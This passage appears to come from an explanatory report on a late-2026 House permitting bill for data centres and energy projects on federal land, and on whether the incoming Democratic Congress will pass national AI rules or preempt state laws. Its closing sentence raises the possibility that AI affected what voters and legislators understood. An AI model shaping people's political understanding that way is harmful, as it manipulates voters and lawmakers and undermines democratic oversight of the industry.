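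Four weeks after the midterms, the outgoing House passed a permitting bill by 249 votes to 176. It would speed approval of data centres and renewable energy projects on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) adds that the bill limits when and for how long opponents can challenge projects in court. The timing suggests that officials can act against a public mood even just after an election, although 46 Democrats voted for the bill, both parties had helped to write it, and many supporters wanted cheaper energy and housing. People who voted against a data centre in their own city may also accept some on federal land.

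Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They can block a federal law that only removes state protections, but they can't pass stricter rules alone, because those need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If Congress adopts a strong national minimum, public concern will have persisted despite a costly campaign against it. If the concern persists but Congress overrides state laws without effective federal rules, the industry will have avoided a check that most voters wanted. Investigators would then have to find out whether lobbying alone caused this or whether AI also affected what voters and legislators understood.
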